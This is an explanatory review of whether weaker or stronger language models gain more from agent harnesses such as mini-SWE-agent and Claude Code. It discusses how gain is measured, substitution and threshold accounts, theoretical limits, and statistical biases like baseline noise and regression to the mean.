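# Does a model's base capability predict how much a harness improves its task success?

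## What is claimed, and how capability and gain are measured

A language model takes in and produces text, but it cannot by itself open files, run programs or test the code it writes. A harness, which many papers call a scaffold, is the software around the model that gives it tools, carries out the actions it requests, controls how much of the history it sees at each step, and ends the run. Claude Code and OpenCode, which people use to write and repair software with a model, are harnesses. The same model can solve many more tasks in one harness than in another. Engineers and researchers commonly believe that weak models gain the most from a harness, and that the gain shrinks as capability rises. This claim is hard to state precisely because "capability" and "gain" can each mean several things.

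*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) counts software as an agent harness only if it does four things while the model works. It runs a loop of reasoning, action and observation; it offers tools that let the model perceive and change something outside itself; it manages the model's context, the text the model can see at one time; and it has at least one control, such as a step limit or an automatic check, that does not depend on the model following instructions. "Harness" also has an older, different sense, as in the "evaluation harness" of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from GitHub projects, which grades the work after the model has stopped.

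### One repair job in two harnesses

Without tools, a model can only reply in text, as Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains. If a user asks it to fix the failing tests in a software project, it has the tests and code only if the user pastes them in, and it can't run the patch it suggests.

mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, adds a loop and a command line and little else. The model replies with a shell command that runs the test suite. The harness executes the command, appends the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The model then requests a search for the function named in the error, prints the file, writes a command that changes the faulty line, and runs the tests again. According to SWE-agent, the Princeton and Stanford project behind it, the core of the program is some 100 lines of Python. Bash, the usual Unix command line, is the only tool, each command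 runs independently of the last, and every step simply adds to the history. Read strictly, de Macedo's condition about managing context would shut mini-SWE-agent out of the category, though the studies that compare harnesses count it as one.

In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a fuller harness by adding parts to mini-SWE-agent, and these parts are typical of fuller harnesses. The model finds files with a search tool, reads a limited section of one, and changes a passage with an editing tool, instead of composing a shell command for each step. It keeps a short to-do list with at most one item in progress, and the harness sends a reminder if the list goes stale. It can pass part of the work, such as writing a new test, to a subagent, which is a separate run with a fresh history and a restricted set of tools that sends back a report. When a command prints too much,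 the harness saves the output to disk and leaves only the path and a preview in the conversation. If the history still grows too long, a model summarises it. Product-level harnesses go further. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) counts 25 tools in OpenCode and 23 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, compared with one in mini-SWE-agent.

These additions can also do harm. Anthropic warns that when Claude Code summarises a long conversation, detailed instructions from its early part may disappear.

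### Baseline, gain and headroom

The baseline is a model's success rate without the harness under test, either when answering directly or in a minimal harness. The gain is the success rate with the harness minus the baseline, in percentage points. Headroom is the highest score the benchmark allows, here 100%, minus the baseline. The numbers below are invented, and both models attempt the same tasks.

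| | Minimal harness (baseline) | Full harness | Gain | Headroom | Gain as share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (weaker) | 20% | 36% | 16 points | 80 points | 20% |
| Model B (stronger) | 70% | 82% | 12 points | 30 points | 40% |

If p₀ is the baseline score and p₁ is the score in the full harness, the gain is p₁ − p₀ and the share is (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀).

A crossed design runs every chosen model in every chosen harness on the same tasks. Hu and colleagues ran ten models in two harnesses on three benchmarks, for 60 combinations. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) crossed five harnesses with four small models. In the table, Model A scores 36% in the full harness and Model B scores 70% in the minimal one, but those two scores are not enough to tell how much of the 34-point difference is due to the models. With all four scores, one can subtract one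 model's gain from the other's. The 4-point result is the interaction, the statistical term for a harness effect that differs from model to model.

The measured gain depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and measured other harnesses against the leaderboard's own general-purpose harness. They point out that many of the same harnesses would look far better against a baseline with no tool calls. Changing the baseline can even reverse which model gains more, with the same models and harness. Suppose the tasks in the table require changes to files, so that both models score 0% in direct answering. Against that baseline, the full harness adds 36 points for Model A and 82 for Model B, so the stronger model gains more.

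A study can also report the gap between a model's best and worst harness, which requires no baseline. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks such as web research and file reading. One harness, a plain loop of reasoning and action, was the baseline, but Starace's primary statistic for comparing models was the gap between best and worst. This gap is never negative, so it cannot show whether a more elaborate harness helped. On GAIA's easier level, Claude Opus 4.7 had a gap of 13 points when Starace counted crashed runs as failures, and its best harness was the plain loop.

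### Four claims behind one slogan

The simplest version of the claim is an inverse relation, in which models with lower baselines gain more points. Hu and colleagues describe their issue-repair results this way, with complex harnesses mainly compensating for weaker models. Before collecting any data, Starace registered a similar prediction, that gaps between harnesses would be smaller for frontier models than for mid-tier ones. The invented table fits the claim, since Model A gains 16 points and Model B gains 12.

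Another possible claim is that weaker models recover a larger share of their failures. The table contradicts this, since the full harness recovers a fifth of Model A's failures and two fifths of Model B's. This claim is stronger than the claim that weaker models gain more points. If the harness lowers neither model's success rate and the weaker model recovers a larger share of its failures, it must also gain more points, because it had more failures to begin with. But a weaker model can gain more points without recovering a larger share.

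Real scores can also compare differently depending on whether gains are measured in absolute terms or as shares of headroom. Wang and Huang replaced a 0.75-billion-parameter model with a 4.7-billion-parameter one in each of their harnesses. The mean score rose by 0.30 from 0.664 in Mingbird, a harness they wrote for small models, and by 0.72 from 0.172 in a simpler harness called pi. As shares of headroom, the two rises are about 90% and 87%, so Mingbird's smaller absolute rise mostly reflects how little room was left. Here the model changes and the harness stays fixed, but the arithmetic is the same as when the harness changes. Percentages are also hard to interpret near 0% and 100%, so neither absolute gain nor share of headroom is a neutral measure.

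A third claim is that stronger models need a simpler harness. SWE-agent's developers say that much of the special tooling they built in 2024 is no longer needed for a useful agent, because models have become more capable. In March 2026 Anthropic described the same experience with a harness for building whole applications. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached its perceived context limit, so the harness periodically cleared the context and started a fresh agent from written notes. Opus 4.5 mostly stopped doing this, so Anthropic removed the resets. With Opus 4.6 it also stopped dividing the work into one-feature sprints, but kept a planner and an evaluator because both still helped.

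The table shows why this is a separate claim. Model B gains fewer points than Model A but still does best in the full harness, and a developer who gave it the minimal one would lose 12 points. Whether a model needs the full harness depends on the target success rate. If the target is 65%, the minimal harness is enough for Model B, and neither harness is enough for Model A. The evidence for this claim is also looser. SWE-agent reports that mini-SWE-agent scores 74% on SWE-bench Verified, the human-filtered subset of the benchmark. This shows that a strong model can score well with a very small harness, but not that it would gain nothing from a larger one.

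The boldest claim is that harness choice will stop mattering as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, has figures that seem to support this. On SWE-bench Verified, scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness, while those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The narrowing is probably real, but it could be smaller or larger than it looks. The older model has six harnesses and the newer pair has three, which tends to shrink the newer models' range, while combining two Opus versions may widen it.

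Even a clear narrowing on one benchmark would not establish the forecast. If a successor to Model B scores 95% in the minimal harness, no harness can add more than 5 points on those tasks, but people will then give it harder tasks, on which it may start at 20% again. Anthropic's engineer allows that scaffolding may matter less over time in some cases, but concludes that the space of useful harness designs moves and "doesn't shrink as models improve". Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports that on BrowseComp, a test of web research, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% whatever budget it had for compaction, the summarising of its own past context, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same setup. So one part of a harness can become useless with a better model while another starts to help. Gundlach and colleagues mention that future models may simply build the tools they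 need, but think it more likely that harnesses will stay as important or become more so. They call this speculation.

### What stands in for "base capability"

All four claims order models from weak to strong, and studies do this in at least six ways.

The most literal measure of base capability is the model's score with no harness. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) uses this measure. GPT-5.4-mini, called directly, averages 0.488 over four benchmarks, and harnesses that other models built for it add 0.275 on average. This baseline makes sense for questions that a single reply can answer, but nearly every model scores zero on repairing a repository without a harness, so the baseline cannot rank them on that task.

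Researchers who study coding agents therefore often use the score in a minimal harness. SWE-bench keeps a "Bash Only" leaderboard that runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, so that differences in score come from the models. But a score in a minimal harness also depends on whether the model replies in the format that harness accepts. In Wang and Huang's experiment, the 4.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.150 in mini-SWE-agent and 0.893 in pi, another small harness, which has four tools and a different format for calling them. The first score was low mostly because the model's replies were in a form that mini-SWE-agent rejects. Treating that score as the model's capability would rank the model far too low and make the gain from almost any other harness look enormous. Chance error in the baseline also produces a spurious negative slope between baseline and gain, because the gain is calculated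 by subtracting the baseline.

An outside index avoids that problem by measuring capability on other tasks. Hu and colleagues ordered their ten models by a published Coding Index. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, compared a team of agents with a single agent in customer service and rated each model on service domains other than the one being tested. But a model that is good at one kind of task may be mediocre at another. In Yang and Shi's data, these mismatches were so large that the 95% interval for the slope of gain against capability ran from −1.51 to +0.68, so gain could either fall steeply or rise as capability increases. Test conditions can also differ between the index and the study. Hu and colleagues ran every model with extended reasoning switched off, and an index compiled with reasoning on might rank the same models differently.

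Price or product tier is a cruder measure of capability. Starace uses Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus tiers, which rank one company's models but don't show how far apart they are in capability. The tiers offer no way to place Google's or OpenAI's models except by calling them frontier models too.

Wang and Huang warn that parameter count does not rank models from different families by capability. Their largest model has 35.5 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for any one token, and in an earlier comparison the 4.7-billion-parameter model outscored it on the same eighteen tasks. Compression also makes parameter counts harder to compare, because the published versions of their models store parameters at different precisions.

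Studies that compare successive generations of a model, as the survey does with Claude, use release date as a proxy for capability. A company can release a small, cheap model after a large one, so a later model is not always stronger. Newer models may also have been trained on the kind of task in the benchmark. Hu and colleagues suspect this has happened with SWE-bench-style repair, and think it could make the models depend less on a harness for those tasks. Gundlach and colleagues add that a company like Anthropic can train its models inside its own harness. In either case, a change in the gain over time would partly reflect familiarity with the task or harness rather than general ability.

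### Why the answer matters

Most published scores are measured with a single harness. If weaker models gain more, a leaderboard with a minimal harness understates them most and exaggerates the lead of the strongest models. If stronger models gain more, the leaderboard leads evaluators to underestimate the models whose limits they most need to know. Starace argues that a score from a single harness is an estimate conditional on that harness, not a property of the model. Gundlach and colleagues found that model rankings also changed substantially between harnesses on most of the benchmarks they examined. They recommend that a leaderboard standardize on the harness people will use if it is meant to predict performance in deployment, and take each model's best result over several harnesses if it is meant to show maximum capability.

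Developers have to decide where to put money and effort. Wang and Huang consider this choice for someone with a single consumer graphics card, who can run a larger model or put better software around a smaller one. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, the best harness lifted GPT-5.4-mini on all four benchmarks above the larger GPT-5.4, which ran without a harness. The result shows that a harness can make up for a smaller model, but not how far ahead the larger model would be with the same harness.

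## Why a harness might help weaker models more, or stronger models more

Whether a harness helps weaker or stronger models more depends on what the harness does. If it supplies planning, checking or memory that a strong model already has, the gain falls as capability rises (the substitution account). If only a capable model can handle its tools and follow a long workflow, the gain rises with capability (the complementarity account). Both can be true of the same harness, in which case the weakest models cannot use it, the strongest do not need it, and the gain peaks in between (the threshold account).

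A rough formula covers all three. Suppose some function, such as checking the work, is worth v points to a model that lacks it. Let q be the chance that the model would perform the function unaided, and u the chance that it properly uses the harness's version. The gain is about v × u × (1 − q), minus any damage the harness does elsewhere. The table sets v at 40 points and uses invented values for the rest.

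| Model | u | q | Substitution only (u = 1 for all) | Complementarity only (q = 0 for all) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.2 | 0.1 | 36 | 8 | 7 |
| Middle | 0.8 | 0.4 | 24 | 32 | 19 |
| Strong | 1.0 | 0.9 | 4 | 40 | 4 |

The value of u is close to 1 when the harness does the job without relying on the model, for instance by running the test suite after every edit. The value of q is 0 when no model could do the job alone, as with running a program. A full harness has many parts, each with its own curve, so there is no reason to expect one law for all harnesses.

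### Substitution

MLE-bench tests machine-learning engineering with tasks from Kaggle data-science competitions. An agent trains a predictive model and earns a medal if it would have placed high enough among the human entrants. Many systems for such tasks prompt a language model for a script through a chat interface. The language model cannot run the script, so an outer program runs it, returns the errors, stores the candidate solutions in a tree and selects which one to refine next.

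*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested Malena, a single 24-hour session in which the model has a shell, files and a few small tools, against four published harnesses, using the same models, hardware and time limit. With the model GLM 5.2, Malena won a medal in 62.5% of the competitions, against 47.1% for the best of the others. The run records show that the model settled on one general pipeline and spent the rest of the session varying it and reusing its own earlier work. This may explain the result, since the model was already doing the search that the other harnesses impose. An elaborate harness, the tree-search system MLEvolve, had a higher average than Malena only with the smaller Gemma 4 31B, and there the confidence intervals overlapped. The result for strong models is therefore much firmer than the evidence that weak models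 still benefit from an elaborate harness.

Some functions of a harness are hard for a better model to replace. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) predicts that detailed step-by-step instructions and retrieval tricks will become unnecessary as models improve, but that a task longer than the context window will always need some harness. Memory between calls is also hard to replace. In *Battery-Sim-Agent*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026) had a model adjust the parameters of a battery simulator over 15 rounds. When they removed the record of earlier rounds, the average error of Qwen2.5-32B rose from 3.3% to 32.9% on eight test cases. A more capable model might not make up for the missing record, since it can't recall rounds that aren't in its context.

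If removing a planner or checker hurt strong models as much as weak ones, that would be evidence against the substitution account. In Anthropic's experience, a planner and an evaluator still helped Opus 4.6, which is some evidence against the account, but there was no weaker model for comparison.

### Complementarity and the threshold

*The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that a more informative harness helped all three models tested, but helped GPT-5 Mini more than it helped Qwen2.5-3B or Qwen2.5-7B. The models worked in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The sparsest harness describes each tool in one line. A second adds, after every step, a list of the tools that would work at that moment. The richest also explains how the tools depend on one another and reports what the agent is carrying. On the hardest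 chore, which involves finding and placing two objects, GPT-5 Mini's score rose from 17.1% with the sparsest harness to 61.0% with the richest, while the Qwen models scored zero in most configurations.

A list of permitted actions is of little use to a model that cannot plan the eight sub-goals of the chore, so such hints may not help weak models most. The study shows that gain can rise with capability, but it cannot show how steeply because it tested only three models, one of them from a different company and running at high reasoning effort. If a weak model gained more than a strong one from a long and demanding workflow, that would count against complementarity.

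Some small models fail in a harness that larger models can use, as the threshold account predicts. *FrogNano* (2026) first ran the small model Qwen3.5-4B in a harness with a prescribed workflow, a multi-purpose file editor and a special action for finishing. About 96% of runs hit the turn limit, often without submitting anything. It then used a lighter harness that has five ordinary tools and treats any reply without a tool call as the final answer. The larger MiniMax-M2.5 scored 66.5% in both harnesses. The threshold therefore depends on the interface as well as the model, and a developer can lower it. Chen and colleagues found a similar gap in the battery task, where average error was 30.1% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 4.0% with 14 billion and 3.3% with 32 billion. They did not run each model without the framework, so these figures show where the threshold lies but not how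 much the framework helped.

It is harder to establish that the gain from a harness rises with capability and then falls. Hu and colleagues propose a threshold to explain why the middle models of one family gained most in their coding tests. But a gain that only rises or only falls across the tested models can also be made to fit this account, as one side of a peak. A fair test therefore needs models on both sides of the supposed peak. If the gain were largest for the weakest model that can finish a run, or still rising at the strongest model available, the threshold would add little to the explanation.

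### When the harness does harm

Substitution alone can reduce a harness's gain to zero but not below it. The gain becomes negative only if the harness does damage, for example by imposing a worse strategy than the model would have followed. Brilliantov and colleagues tested this with GLM 5.2. In some runs the harness used a fixed rule to choose which earlier solution to refine, such as always taking the best-scoring one. In others the model managed its own session. The model won more medals when it managed its own session than under any fixed rule, although its true lead over one of the rules could be as small as 0.4 points. Adding a prompt that encouraged the model to delegate to subagents lowered the medal rate from 55.7% to 45.2%, a drop that could be due to chance. With three parallel agents that broadcast messages to one another, the rate was only 33.3%, well below what chance would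 explain.

General coding harnesses can also lower success rates. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compares mini-SWE-agent with three other harnesses, using four models on 58 chains of coding tasks. None of the three raised any model's first-attempt success rate above its rate with mini-SWE-agent, and in five of the twelve comparisons the whole confidence interval for the difference was below zero. GLM-5.3-Flash broke previously passing tests in 26% of chains with mini-SWE-agent and in 36% to 62% with the other harnesses.

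If stronger models have better strategies of their own, a harness that makes models abandon their strategies can harm stronger models more. This harm alone can produce an inverse relation between base capability and improvement from the harness. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) cites earlier work on prompting for software tasks in which some interventions became less useful, or harmful, for stronger models.

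### Chain-of-thought prompting, then and now

Chain-of-thought prompting means instructing a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. It is a prompt and not a harness, but researchers have studied it for longer. At first it helped stronger models more, but it has since shifted towards helping weaker models more.

Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022 and found that it helped only above a certain model size. *LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity* (2025) describes the result more mildly, as a boost "especially for larger models". The effect was large where the method worked, with *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reporting a rise from 16% to 47% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This pattern fits the idea that harnesses help stronger models more, since writing out the steps only helps a model that gets most of them right.

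Developers have since trained models on large amounts of step-by-step reasoning. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) observes that such models write out their steps without being told to, and asks whether the standard instruction to do so now interferes with them.

This also makes the gain hard to measure. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) report in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that most published comparisons did nothing to stop the model from reasoning in what was supposed to be its direct answer. They compared answers that a model gave when asked for the answer alone with answers it was forced to give directly. The most accurate of their 36 models gained 2.7 points from chain-of-thought over its requested answers, which is roughly the value of the prompt, and 16.0 points over its forced answers, which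 is roughly the value of the reasoning. So a model can stop needing the instruction to reason while depending on the reasoning as much as ever. Across all 36 models, however, using forced answers shrank the measured advantage of stronger models and reversed which model gained more in about one pair in five.

### What a single pass cannot compute

Even if models can take over chain-of-thought, they may not be able to take over everything a harness does. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) proves a limit using the problem of finding a route through a directed graph.

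Suppose a map has N places joined by one-way streets, and the task is to determine whether any route leads from s to t. Inside the harness, the model only has to look up whether a street runs directly from one given place to another. The harness keeps a list of the places reached so far. In each round, it queries the model about streets from the newest places to places not yet on the list, and adds the places those streets reach. When a round adds nothing, the answer is yes if t is on the list. This takes at most N² queries and an amount of memory proportional to N.

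Without the harness, the model must answer from the whole map by itself. Most language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, any such transformer of polynomial size can be simulated by TC⁰ circuits, which have constant depth and can include gates that output the majority of their inputs. The route problem is complete for NL, the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve with logarithmic memory. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ circuits cannot solve every problem in NL, in which case no transformer of this kind can answer correctly for every map.

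A chain of thought does not take the model beyond TC⁰ if its length grows only logarithmically with the input size n. If the chain has c·log₂ n steps and each step is one of k symbols, there are about k^(c·log₂ n) = n^(c·log₂ k) possible chains. That number is polynomial in n, so a constant-depth circuit can check every chain in parallel.

The theorem shows that a model can get every step right and still be unable to do the whole search in one pass, so better answers to the small questions would not make that harness redundant. However, the theorem concerns the hardest maps of unlimited size and does not cover long chains of thought. Current reasoning models write thousands of tokens, so the theorem doesn't show that they need outside help with any particular map.

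Gai and colleagues looked for the same gap in practice. They trained 0.68-million-parameter transformers on puzzles such as Sokoban, in which a player pushes a box onto a target. One harness ran A* search. It kept a queue of board positions, always expanded the one with the lowest sum of moves made and estimated distance left, and considered only the two moves the model rated most likely. With this harness, the model solved 99% of puzzles like those in training, and 98% when longer solutions were more common. The researchers then wrote out the searches as text and trained new models of the same size to produce the whole search without the harness. Those trained from scratch did worse than the original model without a harness, and those that started from the original model stayed close to its level. Longer training and twenty times as many examples barely helped.

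Larger student models did better. With a harness that backtracked on bad moves, the largest students outperformed the teacher on Sokoban. With A* search, the gap between student and teacher shrank from 0.65 to 0.13.

Longer reasoning also worked in a separate test on arithmetic problems with 20 operations. The harness drew 16 candidates for each step, and a perfect checker picked a valid one. A model trained to write only the first few steps did far worse alone than in the harness. Accuracy without the harness jumped when the number of written steps rose from 18 to 19, and from 19 on the model did as well alone as in the harness.

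The evidence that students can absorb simpler harnesses is weaker. The harness in this case was a rule that deletes the last four symbols of a bracket sequence when a checker finds an error. The student nearly matched its teacher on familiar sequences, but the original model already scored 94.7% on those. On sequences with a different mix of brackets, the best students reached about 68%, while the teacher with a perfect checker reached 87%.

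A pretrained model showed the same gap on competition mathematics. Qwen3-1.7B solved about 31% of the problems in a single call. It reached 43.6% in a tree of 85 calls, where the lowest level drafts solutions and each higher level writes a new one from those below. A student of the same size levelled off near 36%, while a student built on the 4-billion-parameter version scored higher than the tree, which was its teacher. The larger student therefore didn't need the harness to reach the smaller model's harnessed score, but this result doesn't show how much the larger model would gain from the same harness.

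Results from QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model trained specifically to write olympiad proofs, suggest that the gain can survive. Gai and colleagues found no clear benefit from trees of five to seven calls, but a clear one from a tree of 40. They deliberately chose problems of medium difficulty, reasoning that the harness would mostly merge wrong proofs on harder problems and that a single call would be enough for easier ones. This reasoning applies the threshold account to problems instead of models. The record of the 40-call tree is about 1.4 million tokens long, which exceeds the context window of 262,000 tokens, so a student model could not be trained on all of it at once.

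### Training the harness into the model

A result in *Training with Harnesses* (Zhao, Ma and Zhang, 2026) points the other way. The paper's classification harness retrieves similar labelled cases, has the model draft an answer, then retrieves cases for and against the draft and has the model decide. During training, Qwen3-8B answers without the harness. A frozen copy, given the material the harness assembled, assigns probabilities to each token of that answer, and training moves Qwen3-8B's probabilities closer to the copy's.

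| Qwen3-8B | Legal charges (F1 score, %) | Chemical reaction types (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, no harness | 55.3 | 30.1 |
| Before training, with harness | 60.2 | 79.0 |
| After training, no harness | 69.5 | 90.8 |
| After training, with harness | 68.4 | 83.6 |

The model's size stayed the same, but the gain from the harness fell from almost 5 points to −1 on legal charges and from 49 to −7 on reactions. In one legal case that Zhao and colleagues examined closely, the trained model considered several charges when it ran without the harness. The harness disrupted this by retrieving cases that clustered around an obvious but wrong charge.

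This is consistent with the theorem, because the harness makes only two model calls per question, while the student is a much larger model with room for thousands of tokens of reasoning. The harness also doesn't account for the whole improvement, since the training used labelled cases. With ordinary reinforcement learning and no harness, the model scored 62.4 on legal charges and 90.0 on reactions, higher than the untrained model scored with the harness. Practice on the task therefore replaced much of what the harness supplied. Zhao and colleagues add that training can teach a model a way of reasoning but can't give it live access to the outside world.

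For this reason, task familiarity, which also tends to grow from one model generation to the next, is an alternative to general capability as a predictor of gain. Brilliantov and colleagues suspect that post-training matters more than scale, a hypothesis they call "Post-training ate the harness". Their evidence comes from the DeepSeek V4 family, whose preview releases did about as well through a chat interface as in a coding environment. The final releases, which had comparable base models but much more training as coding agents, did clearly better in the coding environment. So agent training seems to increase the gain from a shell and files while reducing the need for additional search rules and orchestration. Gain could therefore rise with such training in a study whose baseline is direct answering, but fall in one whose baseline is a minimal harness.

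Familiarity can also be specific to one harness. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in their sparsest ALFWorld harness, then tested it in the richer ones. It scored 20.7 and 22.5 points lower than when they trained it in those harnesses from the start. When they instead renamed and regrouped the tools, the model trained in the sparse harness succeeded on 2.7% of tasks, compared with 13.5% for the same model before training. Parameter count cannot explain either difference, because both comparisons use the same 7B model.

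To separate the effect of general capability from that of familiarity, an experimenter would need tasks and harnesses that the strong models have not trained on. Strong models should still gain little there if general capability makes a harness redundant, but they should gain more if familiarity is the reason. Hu and colleagues found that stronger models gained more on newer kinds of coding task, which fits the familiarity explanation, but those tasks were also more complex.

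## How noise in the baseline produces a false inverse relation

Suppose a harness adds exactly 10 points to every model's success rate. Two models would each solve half of the tasks without it in the long run, but one is lucky in its baseline run and scores 57%, while the other is unlucky and scores 43%. With the harness, both score about 60%. The measured gain is then about 3 points for the apparently stronger model and 17 for the apparently weaker one, even though the models differ only by luck. Because the gain is the harness score minus the baseline score, luck that raises the baseline lowers the gain by the same amount. Statisticians call this mathematical coupling.

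Medical researchers encountered this problem decades ago. Many trials of blood-pressure drugs reported that pressure fell most in the patients whose pressure was highest at the start, and doctors concluded that the drugs were more potent in those patients. In *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013) write that this association disappeared under more suitable analysis. Yang and Shi, who raised the problem in research on language-model agents, cite a 2007 review of it by the medical statisticians Tu and Gilthorpe.

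### The slope that noise alone produces

Yang and Shi prove a short lemma that gives the size of the effect. Let p be a model's true baseline, the success rate it would reach over an unlimited number of tasks of this kind. A benchmark measures B = p + e, where e is a chance error that averages zero. The true gain is g + βp. Here g is a constant and β is the slope that a study wants to know. If β = 0, capability makes no difference to the gain, and if β = −0.3, a model that is 10 points better gains 3 points less. The score in the harness, F, has a chance error of its own, u. The measured gain Δ is then

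Δ = F − B = (p + g + βp + u) − (p + e) = g + βp + u − e.

The true baseline cancels, apart from its real effect βp, but the error e stays in the gain with a minus sign.

A least-squares line of gain on measured baseline has the slope Cov(Δ, B) / Var(B), the covariance of the two quantities divided by the variance of the baseline. Write σp² for the variance of the true baselines across models and σe² for the variance of the baseline error. If the errors are independent of each other and of ability, then

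Cov(Δ, B) = βσp² − σe² and Var(B) = σp² + σe².

Let λ = σp² / (σp² + σe²), the share of the variance in measured baselines that is real. As the number of models grows, the fitted slope tends to

λβ − (1 − λ).

Noise therefore multiplies the true slope β by λ and then subtracts 1 − λ. When β is zero, the fitted slope is −(1 − λ), which is negative whenever there is any noise.

For example, a harness might help all models equally, and their true success rates might have a standard deviation of 10 points around 50%. If tasks are independent, the score of a model with true success rate p on N tasks has a binomial error variance of p(1 − p)/N, or about 0.25/N here.

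| Tasks | Standard error of one baseline | λ | False slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.2 points | 0.44 | −0.56 |
| 50 | 7.1 points | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 0.95 | −0.05 |

With 50 tasks, a model that scores 10 points higher at baseline will seem to gain 3.3 points less from the harness. The spread of the models' true success rates matters as much as the number of tasks. If those rates have a standard deviation of only 3 points, even 500 tasks give a false slope of −0.36.

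Adding more models makes the estimated slope more precise but does not remove its bias. Guolo (2021), in *Measurement errors in control risk regression*, simulated the equivalent problem in medicine, where researchers pool many trials and relate the illness rate among treated patients to the rate in the control group. Confidence intervals from the uncorrected regression missed the true slope too often, and increasing the number of trials from 10 to 50 did not improve them.

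### When both scores come from the same tasks

The table assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent. In a crossed design they are not, because the model attempts the same tasks in both harnesses. If the benchmark happens to contain tasks that suit a model, it probably scores too high in both, and some of the error cancels in the gain. Yang and Shi extend the lemma to this case. With a covariance σue between the two errors, the fitted slope tends to

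λβ − (σe² − σue) / (σp² + σe²).

If the errors have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, the false part of the slope becomes −(1 − ρ)(1 − λ). It is zero only if the errors are identical.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives some evidence of how large ρ is. It compares a very large number of pairs of systems on shared questions, including SWE-bench tasks. On most benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two systems' scores was about the same as the variance of one system's score. Independent errors would have made it twice as large, so ρ must be near one half. That would halve the false slopes in the table, to −0.28, −0.17 and −0.02. These figures are rough, because errors may be more or less correlated between two harnesses around one model than between two different models.

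Repeated runs give a similar estimate of the noise. Wang separates luck in which questions the benchmark contains from luck in which answers the model gives, and only the second kind changes when the same tasks are run again. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this second kind by running three models in two harnesses on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times in each setting. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points. The variation persisted at temperature zero, where the model should always pick its most likely next word. The binomial formula gives about 2 points for scores like these. Runs usually vary less because an agent solves some tasks every time and others never, and those tasks add no variation between runs.

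Luck of this kind affects each harness separately. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks corresponds to 4.7 points on 50 tasks, which produces a false slope of −0.18 in the worked example. A small crossed study should therefore show about half the distortion in the table, or nearly all of it if the baseline and harness scores come from different sets of tasks.

### Choosing models or tasks because they scored badly

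Regression to the mean causes a related error, even when no line is fitted. A score that is extreme partly by chance will usually be less extreme the next time. If ability and error are roughly normal, the best estimate of a model's true baseline is the group average plus λ times the model's measured distance from that average. In the 50-task example, a model that scored 30% has an expected true rate of 36.7%. If it were run again in the same harness, its score would rise by 6.7 points on average, or by 11.1 points with 20 tasks. A developer who tests a new harness on the models that did worst will see this improvement whatever the harness does. The developer can avoid the error by running the baseline again after choosing the models and using only the new baseline.

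Selecting tasks that the model failed at first has the same effect. In one of the harnesses that Bjarnason and colleagues used, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts. So with four more attempts and nothing else changed, it would solve 28% of the tasks it failed at first. Someone who tried a new harness four times on each of those failed tasks could report that it solved more than a quarter of them, even if the harness added nothing.

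Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, addressed a similar problem in research on training. Duan took mathematics problems that a base model solved in at most 10% of samples and tested whether separate training runs improved the same ones. Each run's gain subtracted the same noisy estimate of the base model's success rate, so an error in that estimate could make the runs appear to agree. Duan measured agreement as the highest correlation that any predictor could be expected to reach with the average gain. It was 0.89 for one base model and 0.90 for the other. When the two sides of each comparison used separate baseline samples, it fell to 0.80 and 0.84, so most of the agreement remained. The shared error may not explain the whole drop, because some of the new baselines also used fewer samples.

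### Reporting the best of several harnesses

A study that runs a model in several harnesses and reports the best result tends to pick the luckiest harness. If the harnesses are equally good and their errors are independent and normal, the best score is expected to exceed the average by 0.56 standard errors with two harnesses, 0.85 with three, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. With four harnesses and a standard error of 7 points (typical for 50 tasks near 50% accuracy), the expected lead is about 7 points. When all harnesses run the same tasks, the errors they share don't affect the lead, so an error correlation of one half reduces it to about 5 points.

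This bias also varies with capability. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N), which is largest at p = 0.5, so chance affects the score less when a model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. With four harnesses and 50 independent tasks, the expected lead is 7.3 points for a model at 50%, 5.8 points at 80% and 4.4 points at 90%. Even if no harness is better than another, gains measured this way would rise with capability among models that score from 10% to 50% and fall among those from 50% to 90%.

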